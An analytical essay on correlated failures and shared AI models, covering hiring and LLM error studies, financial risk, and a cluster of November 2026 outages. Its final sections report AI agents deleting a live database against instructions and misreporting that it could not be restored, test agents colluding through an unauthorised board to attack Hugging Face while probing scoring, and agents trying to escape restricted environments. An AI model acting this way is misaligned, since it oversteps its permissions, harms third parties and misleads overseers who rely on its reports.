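A correlation of 0.3 can arise if, on 30% of days, a shared condition makes either all the systems fail or none of them, and on the other days they fail independently. All 100 systems then fail together about once every 333 days. If they always failed independently, the chance of even ten failing on a given day would be about one in 13 million.

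The correlated systems also have no failures on 55% of days, compared with 37% for the other group. Someone who watched both groups for 100 days would have a 74% chance of never seeing the correlated group fail completely, and could easily conclude that it was safer.

Correlation also reduces the value of a second check. If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10%, that share is 1% if the misses are independent and 6.4% if their correlation is 0.6. In the correlated case, the second checker catches 36% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90%.

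### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

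Suppose only the best of three candidates is worth hiring. A firm's own ranking puts that person first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time. I used the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate.

| | Competitor uses its own ranking | Competitor uses the algorithm |
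|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.2% | 43.7% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. But when both firms use it, each has a 43.7% chance of hiring the best candidate, down from 44.2% before. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas with a second, independent ranking, one of them might have made the hire.

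Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, so the firm that hires second gains from using its own independent ranking. The other is that this firm does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because better candidates are then left to hire.

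The proof starts with a firm whose competitor already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as people, the firm prefers its own ranking, but if the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But it does worse than when neither firm used the algorithm, because its competitor is now stronger. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer to use it, even though both would be better off if neither did.

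The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three firms, each firm's expected gain falls from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another example total welfare falls by about 4%. Under a different standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and an algorithm that is much more accurate than people improves hiring even when every firm uses it.

Later work also suggests that this effect is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms choose rationally whether to share a model, the loss can only be modest. The possibility of rare, very large failures is therefore a better reason to worry about shared models than a slight fall in average quality.

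### Applicants whom every firm rejects

A loss that is small on average can still be large for particular people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines whether decision-makers who share algorithms all reject the same people. It measures this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of applicants whom every firm rejects.

Suppose 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If their rankings were independent and random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 75% if all 20 firms used the same ranking.

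In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. They randomly assigned each firm one of 20 language models made by five companies. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were a poor fit for the job.

The same researchers then simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. When firms shared a model, the applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they ranked higher, because several firms made offers to the same people, who could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when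 all firms used the same model.

In the markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest of the best-qualified applicants when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They hired the most of these applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost diversity.

### How often language models make the same mistake

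Kim and colleagues also measured shared mistakes directly, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Collection | Models | Agreement when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
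| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. They can still share fewer mistakes overall, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak models each get 40% of questions wrong, independently, and agree on 40% of the questions both get wrong. They give the same wrong answer to 6.4% of all questions. Suppose two strong models each get 10% wrong, are both wrong on 6%, and agree on 80% of those. They give the same wrong answer to only 4.8% of all questions. But comparing the two models' answers would expose only 52% of a strong model's mistakes, compared with 84% of a weak one's.

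Some of the agreement may also come from the test questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, while a good model may be more likely to choose one that is nearly right. If the answer key contains a mistake, two excellent models will agree on an answer that the test counts as wrong.

Other tests have found the same pattern. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six other questions, 36 did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

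Such agreement also affects tests in which one AI marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was greatest for models from the judge's own company or family. A company that uses one AI model to approve another's actions could overestimate the second model's safety in the same way.

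### What finance has observed and what it infers

Financial institutions that use the same model may all sell at once. In the London School of Economics lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that most banks and their regulators will probably end up using the same few models. If these models detect a risk at the same moment, the banks all sell, nobody wants to buy, and prices fall further than the news justifies. This correlated failure can become a cascade if lower prices force other investors to sell too.

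Danielsson's second concern is what he calls "wrong-way risk". People come to trust a model because it does well in normal times, but it has little information about rare crises, when mistakes do the most damage. He says banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. A model could therefore perform very well for several years without anyone having seen how it behaves in a crisis.

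Regulators are supposed to notice risks that no single bank can see, but a regulator that uses the banks' model has the same blind spots they do. If ten banks and their regulator all report that a type of loan is safe, the eleven reports may amount to only one independent judgment.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) give similar warnings in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by the scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. They add that after seeing a mistake, people are quicker to abandon an algorithm than a person. If a flaw is discovered in a model that many institutions share, they could therefore all drop it, and the investments it recommended, at the same time.

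Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that shared models are nothing new in finance. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies supply more than half the market for risk-management systems. AI would increase the danger only if it made decisions more alike than they already are. Cecchetti and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but no measurements of it.

In August 2007, as Danielsson notes, investment funds that followed the same computerised strategies sold their holdings together. This shows that shared strategies can cause a crisis, but it happened long before today's language models, so it doesn't show that these models will lead institutions to adopt shared strategies. Tests have shown that language models often make the same mistakes, but it is still an inference that banks will trade alike because they use them.

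Regulators are poorly placed to check whether AI has made trading more alike. The Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and found that few collected any data on AI-related market correlations, so most of them might not have noticed such a change.

Financial firms also seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions at the time. The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) described faster adoption since 2024, but banks were still cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. For now, this limits the harm shared language models can do, though it would not limit harm from older trading algorithms.

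Shared models could also calm a market. According to Danielsson, an AI may calculate that the best response to a mild shock is to hold its investments or buy more. If many institutions use the same AI, they steady the price together. He still expects monoculture to make a crisis more likely, partly because people's reactions vary more than those of AIs. This too is a prediction, and it depends on how the models assess shocks that are rare in their training data.

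### Testing and repairing a shared component

When many firms share a component, they can all look for the same flaws. Suppose 100 firms can each test 1,000 cases, and a flaw appears in one case in 10,000. If every firm has its own model with its own flaw, each has less than a 10% chance of finding its flaw, so about 90 will miss theirs. If they all share one model and test different cases, the chance that at least one firm finds the flaw is 99.995%. The provider can then repair it once for everybody.

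This works only if firms report what they find and their tests include the conditions that cause the failure. The hundred hospitals could have tested their model on millions of scans without discovering that it misreads the new file format. A faulty repair can also reach every customer at once, so a careful provider would try it on a few first.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also argues in favor of sharing, because one algorithm could pool information that firms would otherwise use separately. In hiring, for example, it could average every firm's estimate of a candidate, giving each firm far more information for its decision. Averaging would not remove any error that all the firms share.

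### Do different vendors make different mistakes?

A firm can also buy models from several vendors. This protects it if one vendor's servers go down, but it protects against one model's mistakes only if the other models don't make the same ones.

Kim and colleagues found that a model's vendor is a poor guide to which other models share its mistakes. In the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar characteristics, and models with the same basic architecture 7.6 points more often. In the Helm data, a shared company added only 2.2 points. In the same regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. A firm that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two models that make very similar mistakes.

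Two models in the Helm data, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests that different vendors' models can be so alike because vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and judge their models with the same tests.

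Correlation can be converted into an effective number of independent models:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between models that act as judges, comparing different models with two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training. For forecasts, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between copies of the same model, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured it between three different models. The table applies the formula to ten models with each correlation. It also gives the share of errors that two checkers would both miss if each missed 10%.

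| Models compared | Error correlation | Ten models are worth | Errors both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, judging | 0.24 | 3.2 independent models | 3.2% |
| Two versions of one model, judging | 0.36–0.39 | 2.2–2.4 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Copies of the same model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 | 7.1% |
| Different models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 | 7.9% |

The two forecasting studies used different questions and methods, so the table doesn't show that different models are more alike than copies of the same model. Forecasting errors would also be correlated without AI, because nearly everyone fails to predict a surprising event. The two judging results are easier to compare, and in them using different models helped, but ten different models were still equivalent to only about three independent ones. Models from different families were not consistently more diverse than models from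 the same family.

Voting among several models gives similarly mixed results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

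On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. The paper's conclusion that voting does not help is too strong, because a lawyer who doesn't know in advance which model is best might still do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

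Models with correlated errors can also outvote better ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* looked at 319 items on which a majority of AI judges was wrong, and grouped the judges by how similar their errors were. For 150 of the items, removing a single group made the majority right.

A firm that wants a second checker should therefore test candidates on its own work and count the errors that both checkers miss. A less accurate model may be the better choice. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, a second that also misses 10%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, leaves 6.4% of errors undetected. A second that misses 20%, but with a correlation of only 0.1, leaves 3.2%.

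## What outages and agent incidents show

Cascades and shared errors are easy to produce in a model, but only real failures can show whether AI is causing them. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* counted seven major outages between November 12 and 17, 2026. Many people suspected AI, but officials have so far connected it to only one of the outages, and only indirectly.

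AI can have four roles in an incident.

| AI's role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system failed for reasons unrelated to AI | The grounding of flights across the United States |
| Indirect cause | AI led people to make a change, and the change caused the failure | The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), by the intelligence director's account |
| Direct cause | An AI system took the harmful action itself | A coding agent's deletion of a company's database |
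| Failed service | An AI system that people relied on stopped working | Interruptions of Claude |

An incident can fit more than one row. When Microsoft's services failed on 12 November, its AI assistant Copilot failed too, although Microsoft denies that AI helped cause the outage.

### Microsoft's outage

At 16:20 UTC that day, many users of Microsoft 365 lost access to their email, and the outage went on for almost 24 hours. The fault was in a gateway, a large group of servers that pass users' requests on to services such as Outlook. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* gives the explanation of Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, who blamed three conditions:

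1. A fix that Microsoft began installing in July contained a hidden defect. Under certain loads, tasks inside a server queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding.
2. About 15 hours before the outage, the meeting service Teams switched to this gateway from another one. This added load and changed the pattern of traffic.
3. Nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before.

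Each condition was harmless alone. The defective code had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, and Teams switches gateways as part of normal operations. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying that the gateway had enough spare capacity to cope with the missing servers. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines, and the problem is worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

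Microsoft's servers began to fail at the busiest time of the American day, and its software, as designed, sent their traffic to the servers that still worked. If the total load stays the same, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining server 16% more work, losing half doubles its work, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the failure, but a separate fault made them ineffective.

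Microsoft's engineers took three hours, until 19:20 UTC, to establish that the main problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Repaired servers then failed again because all the waiting requests arrived at once. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that the usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update, take servers out of service in large groups, restart them, install the update and restart them again.

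IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service, and that some operations did not go ahead. No email was permanently lost, but the article cites the consultancy Anderson Economic Group's estimate of about $7 billion in losses. That is roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users, and nobody can check the estimate without knowing how much of the lost work people caught up on later.

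This outage was a cascade of the kind Perrow's theory describes, and several safeguards made it worse. Microsoft Teams could switch gateways to keep running after a single failure, but the switching added load. Redirecting traffic protects users when a few servers fail, but here it overloaded the remaining servers. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists Microsoft's planned changes, including smaller failure zones and a different way of distributing traffic.

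Microsoft's first statements ruled out AI agents, and according to El Cronista its full report also ruled out the use of AI tools. The second denial matters more because a person can install faulty code that an AI wrote. Microsoft is describing its own failure, but its account is detailed and nothing in it requires AI as an explanation.

### The grounding of American flights

A day later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary explanation, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports at length.

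On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, tried and failed to install a new router (a device that directs data between networks) at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November. He didn't know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself. When he forced the installation, signals flooded a backup copper line and spread across the network.

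The FAA put the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Older equipment became unstable, and 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic had trouble with radar and communications. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The rule that controllers stop departures when they can't trust their instruments worked despite the serious network failure.

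L3Harris emphasises a different cause, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse. It also says it has asked the router's manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to change the software, but the manufacturer told the Associated Press that it had received no such request. Bedford mainly blames the installation, but both explanations could be right, since a forced installation might have exposed an existing incompatibility. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation of the contractor.

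L3Harris's earlier upgrades were little guide to how its new routers would perform, because they involved older equipment. The company did have good reason to think the job was routine. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. But according to FedScoop, it had installed only 400 of the upgraded routers, and just 69 were operating. A second router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also malfunctioned. If both were among the 69, about 3% of the new routers in operation had malfunctioned.

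Neither explanation involves AI. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" the day after the failure. Investigators had not yet found the faulty equipment, so it was too early to rule much out, but the later findings support him.

People have also grounded the country's flights when no new equipment was involved. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that in 2023, contract workers deleted critical files from the system that warns pilots of hazards. If a coding agent had deleted the same files, people would probably now use the incident as a standard example of the danger of AI.

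### United, JPMorgan and Apple

United Airlines delayed flights on the evening of 16 November because it could not give pilots the final weight of their aircraft, which they need for pre-takeoff calculations. Boston 25 News' *United Airlines resolves brief system outage; flights resume* (2026) reports 811 delays and 28 cancellations. United said there was no indication of a cyberattack but did not name the cause. The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* reports no sign of a connection with the FAA's failure three days before. It adds that United grounded flights in August 2025 because of a fault in a system that supplies flight data for calculating weight and balance, but nobody has established that the same system failed again.

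On the same day, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions, which it blamed on a software bug in its on-site hardware. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports a more specific explanation from an FBI official, who told Fox Business that the bank had released new software earlier that day.

Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks also reported problems, but their banks had probably not failed. A payment between two banks needs both to respond, so a customer of a healthy bank who sends money to a Chase account will see a delay. The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* quotes US Bank as saying that the problem had not "directly impacted" its systems. Zelle, a payment network that many banks share, was working too. Anyone who counted outages from customers' complaints would have counted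 one fault several times.

On 17 November, Apple's App Store and music service stopped working for a time, and the hotel company Marriott had trouble with sign-ins on its website and app. Apple blamed an internal update, the Los Angeles Times reports. Neither Apple nor JPMorgan has published an incident report as detailed as Microsoft's, so it can't be ruled out that AI helped write the code that failed, though there is no evidence that it did.

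### Was the cluster a coincidence?

Government officials and company leaders said the Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan failures were unrelated, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. Senator Josh Hawley doubted this, telling reporters that if it was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* reports both his remark and the view of the writer John Herrman that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

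The answer depends on how often large outages normally happen. Suppose they occur independently at a constant average rate, so the number in any six-day period follows a Poisson distribution. A year has about 61 such periods.

| Average number of outages in six days | Chance of seven or more in a given six days | Chance that this happens at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
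| 2 | 0.5% | 24% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 88% |

Hawley's suspicion is reasonable if the average is one, but if it is three, a week like this should happen in most years. It is hard to tell which average is right because there is no agreed definition of a large outage. Marriott's sign-in trouble made the national news just after Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan had all failed, but it might not have in a quiet week. An average based on newspaper reports from quiet weeks would therefore be too low to compare with this week's count.

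The causes of the two failures are better evidence of whether they were linked than their timing is. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and the FAA's trouble began with a router and a faulty cable, so a single mistake or attack could not easily explain both.

### From AI-assisted discovery to a failed network

The NSA outage is the exception. On 17 November the agency's internal network for classified information went offline, and it told some staff to arrive at staggered times. The agency attributed the problem to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that some systems had not restarted as expected after engineers installed repairs for flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* says that multiple sources also connected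 the outage to these repairs.

The two statements are compatible, since organisations often install repairs during planned maintenance. Clayton got at least one detail wrong, dating the PHP alert to about ten days earlier when it was almost four weeks old. The NSA has not published an incident report, but Clayton oversees the agency and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, so the connection is probable.

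AI's connection to the outage starts with the discovery of the flaws. Researchers had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that researchers at the security company Calif built working attacks in early August 2026, using both AI tools and their own expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* reports Wiz's claim that one researcher with AI did in a week what would previously have taken an excellent team months. Wiz has an interest in making its methods sound impressive, but the success of separate teams within a few months supports the broader claim that AI speeds up this work.

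The PHP project released its fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned, because identifying numbers for the flaws had begun to circulate. The flaws could give an attacker full control of a server without a password. According to The Vanguard USA, the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it. Amazon had also detected attempts before the announcement. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) notes that it was unclear how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting them, but the PHP Foundation said three days later that it knew of no successful attack.

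Organisations then had to choose between leaving a dangerous flaw in place and repairing it in a hurry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged them to consider taking offline anything they couldn't repair at once, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. The discovery led to these deliberate interruptions and also to the NSA's outage, but only the NSA's outage was an unforeseen failure.

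Installing a repair quickly makes outages more likely, even if the repair is sound. Suppose one update in a thousand leaves a system unable to restart, and an agency has 3,000 systems. If it updates them over a month, it can expect three failures, about ten days apart. If it updates them all in two days, it can still expect three, but the same engineers have to deal with them together. If the rush also cuts testing and doubles the failure rate, it can expect six.

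Fixing weaknesses found by AI is the best-documented way that greater AI capability has led to disruption, and it fits Warner's preliminary assessment that repairs caused the outages. But the evidence links only one of the seven November outages to such fixes, although The Week cites a Washington Sun report that experts blamed them for most of the failures. Microsoft began installing its defective fix in July, before Calif had built its attacks, and the FAA was replacing a telephone-era cable. The cause of United's outage is unknown, and nobody has said what JPMorgan's new software was for.

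The NSA outage alone doesn't show whether AI did net harm. The flaws had been in PHP for more than ten years, and a criminal or a foreign government could have used them without warning anyone. If the repairs prevented that, they may have prevented far worse outages than this one. Lists of incidents leave out any such benefit because they don't include attacks that never happened.

More episodes like this are likely. In the same week as the NSA outage, Calif announced that it had used AI to help uncover a flaw in Java, another widely used language. Daily Sabah reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that AI could cause more outages because it finds weaknesses so quickly. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. If he is right, the gap between discovery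 and repair will widen for a while. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy expects this to end because "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". However, programmers, and now coding agents, keep adding new flaws.

### Large outages without AI

Three earlier failures show how much damage ordinary software can do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent faulty detection rules to computers that run Windows. The rules referred to a 21st item of data, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory outside that data, and Windows crashed. About 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Most of these computers failed together because they shared a component, not because they passed the fault to one another.

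The Amazon failure of 20 October 2025 began with two copies of a program that keeps internet addresses up to date. One copy was running slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date. That left no address for DynamoDB, a database in Amazon's Virginia region, and the many services that relied on it failed. An observer watching either copy alone could not have seen a mistake. By Amazon's account, the program was conventional automation.

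Nine days later, Microsoft's Azure cloud failed. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* (2025) reports that a bug in the software meant to block invalid settings let one through. Servers that loaded the setting dropped out, and traffic became unbalanced across the rest, which spread the trouble to healthy regions. Microsoft brought the servers back slowly to avoid overloading them.

This outage closely resembles the one in November 2026, including the failed safeguard and the overload on the servers still running. Microsoft's engineers could not have listed in advance the particular combination of a July defect, a Teams switch and a 14% loss of capacity. But they already knew that redirected traffic can spread a failure, because it had happened to them a year before. An outage can therefore surprise the people who run a system even when its general form is familiar. A risk register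 with the entry "overload spreads between servers" would count as foresight if that means anticipating the general kind of failure, but not if it means anticipating the particular combination of events.

Small faults did spread or strike everywhere at once in these cases, which supports the connection premise but not the claim that AI is to blame. Saman Zonouz, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the Anadolu news agency that the recent outages "say more about adding new technology to aging infrastructure than about AI itself". That description fits the FAA's failure well but fits Microsoft's poorly, because Microsoft's defect was worse on the newest machines.

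Zonouz recommends installing changes in stages and testing the procedures for reversing them. Microsoft had installed its fix in stages over several weeks and saw nothing wrong because the dangerous conditions did not occur. Staged installation catches faults that appear soon after a change, but a fault that appears only after three months, when traffic is unusual, needs a different defence, such as barriers that reliably contain it.

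### When an AI agent did the damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases that agents use for development from live databases.

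AI was clearly the direct cause here. The loss was small and reversible, but the agent broke an explicit instruction and then gave its user wrong information about whether he could undo the damage. Anyone who relies on an agent's own report to decide how to respond to an incident could be misled in the same way, just when they need accurate information. The separation that Replit added afterwards was standard practice among software engineers long before AI, so the deletion reflects the agent's permissions as much as the model.

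People disagree about the cause of a similar outage at Amazon. In December 2025, a service that shows cloud customers what they are spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had given the tool broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be true, since the agent chose a drastic action and its permissions allowed it.

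A better way to classify incidents is to ask which action caused the harm and who or what chose it. By that rule, AI was the direct cause at both Replit and Amazon, and excessive permissions contributed to both incidents. If Amazon's description were enough to move its case out of the "direct" category, hardly any case would stay there, because somebody has always given the agent its access.

The episode at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much more serious. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000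 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI expected agents in a hacking test to hack, but not to attack a real company outside the test or to cooperate on that scale. Testing one agent and multiplying the danger by 1,200 would have missed this, because that method works only if the agents act separately. Isolation had made that a reasonable assumption, but it had failed and OpenAI did not notice in time.

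METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Anyone who knew of the cheating METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier could have predicted that agents would look for the scoring system. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would do it together, through another company's computers.

This is the best evidence among these incidents that capable agents can produce consequences nobody foresaw, and it supports the conclusion when read as a claim about foresight. It cannot show how often such things happen, and the agents were in a test that encouraged attacks and ran without the restrictions that apply to ordinary customers. The problem continued after July. The Vanguard USA mentions reports from late October that OpenAI was moving the training of its most advanced models offline after agents in security tests had tried to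 escape from their restricted environments.

### When the AI service itself stops

Claude had several interruptions in 2026. During an outage, a programmer who uses Claude Code can write code by hand or switch to another company's agent, which slows the work but seldom causes an accident. A firm that has built Claude into its customer service has a bigger problem if it no longer employs enough people to answer the calls. The harm comes from having no substitute, as it did for the hospitals that lost their email, and can occur without the AI making a mistake.

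AI assistants also depend on ordinary software. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that during Microsoft's outage, tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants read users' email and calendars returned errors. The models were working, but an assistant that can't open a mailbox can't summarize the day's messages. A company that planned to use AI to get through a failure of its ordinary software would have found that some of the AI's functions depended on that software.

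### What the incident counts leave out

Individual cases can't show whether AI-related failures are becoming more common. StackGen, which sells software for managing cloud systems, counts more than one in ten reported outages as AI-related, about six times the rate in 2023. The count may be right, but StackGen benefits if customers believe that AI makes their systems harder to manage, so it is worth checking what the count includes.

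The share of outages in the November cluster that count as AI-related depends on the definition. If "AI-related" means that an AI system took the action that caused the outage, none of the seven is known to qualify. If it includes indirect causes, the NSA's outage qualifies, and the share is one in seven, or 14%. If it also includes outages in which an AI product stopped working, Microsoft's counts because of Copilot, and the share rises to 29%.

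AI's share of reported outages can also rise because the total falls. Suppose 17 of 1,000 reported outages in 2023 were AI-related. If AI-related outages then tripled to 51 while all others fell to 459, AI's share would rise about sixfold, from 1.7% to 10%, even though total outages had fallen by almost half.

In the Uptime Institute's annual survey of data centre operators, the share who had had an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. But in the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents said their most recent significant outage had cost more than $100,000, and about one in five said it had cost more than $1 million.

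These figures measure something different from StackGen's. Uptime's survey mainly covers data centres, where the most common serious problem is a loss of power, so it may miss a software defect that disables a service while the machines still have power. It also records whether an operator has had an outage, not how many. Most companies were not yet using agents in 2024. The survey is good evidence that data centres became more dependable up to then, but weak evidence about AI's effects since.

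AI use grew at the same time as the incidents StackGen counted. In late 2023, around 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, compared with 25% in November 2026. That is also about a sixfold rise, although the true increase is probably smaller because the bureau broadened its question in between. If AI-related incidents grew only as fast as AI use, the average user was no more likely to have one than before. Firms that use AI also use it for far more tasks than they did in 2023, so the rate per task would have fallen.

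Nobody publishes how many changes and decisions AI systems make or how critical each one is, though those figures would settle this question. Suppose people at a company make 1,000 changes a month to its software, and ten of those changes cause outages. The company then adds coding agents, which make another 4,000 changes a month and cause 20 outages. The agents now account for two-thirds of the outages, although only 0.5% of their changes cause one, compared with 1% of the changes people make. An engineer deciding who should make the next change would care about those rates, but customers would notice three times as many outages as before.

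Even those rates would not be a fair comparison if the agents got the easier changes. A company would have to compare changes of similar difficulty, in systems of similar importance, with the same amount of checking. Outage reports almost never include that information, and researchers run controlled before-and-after studies partly to collect it.

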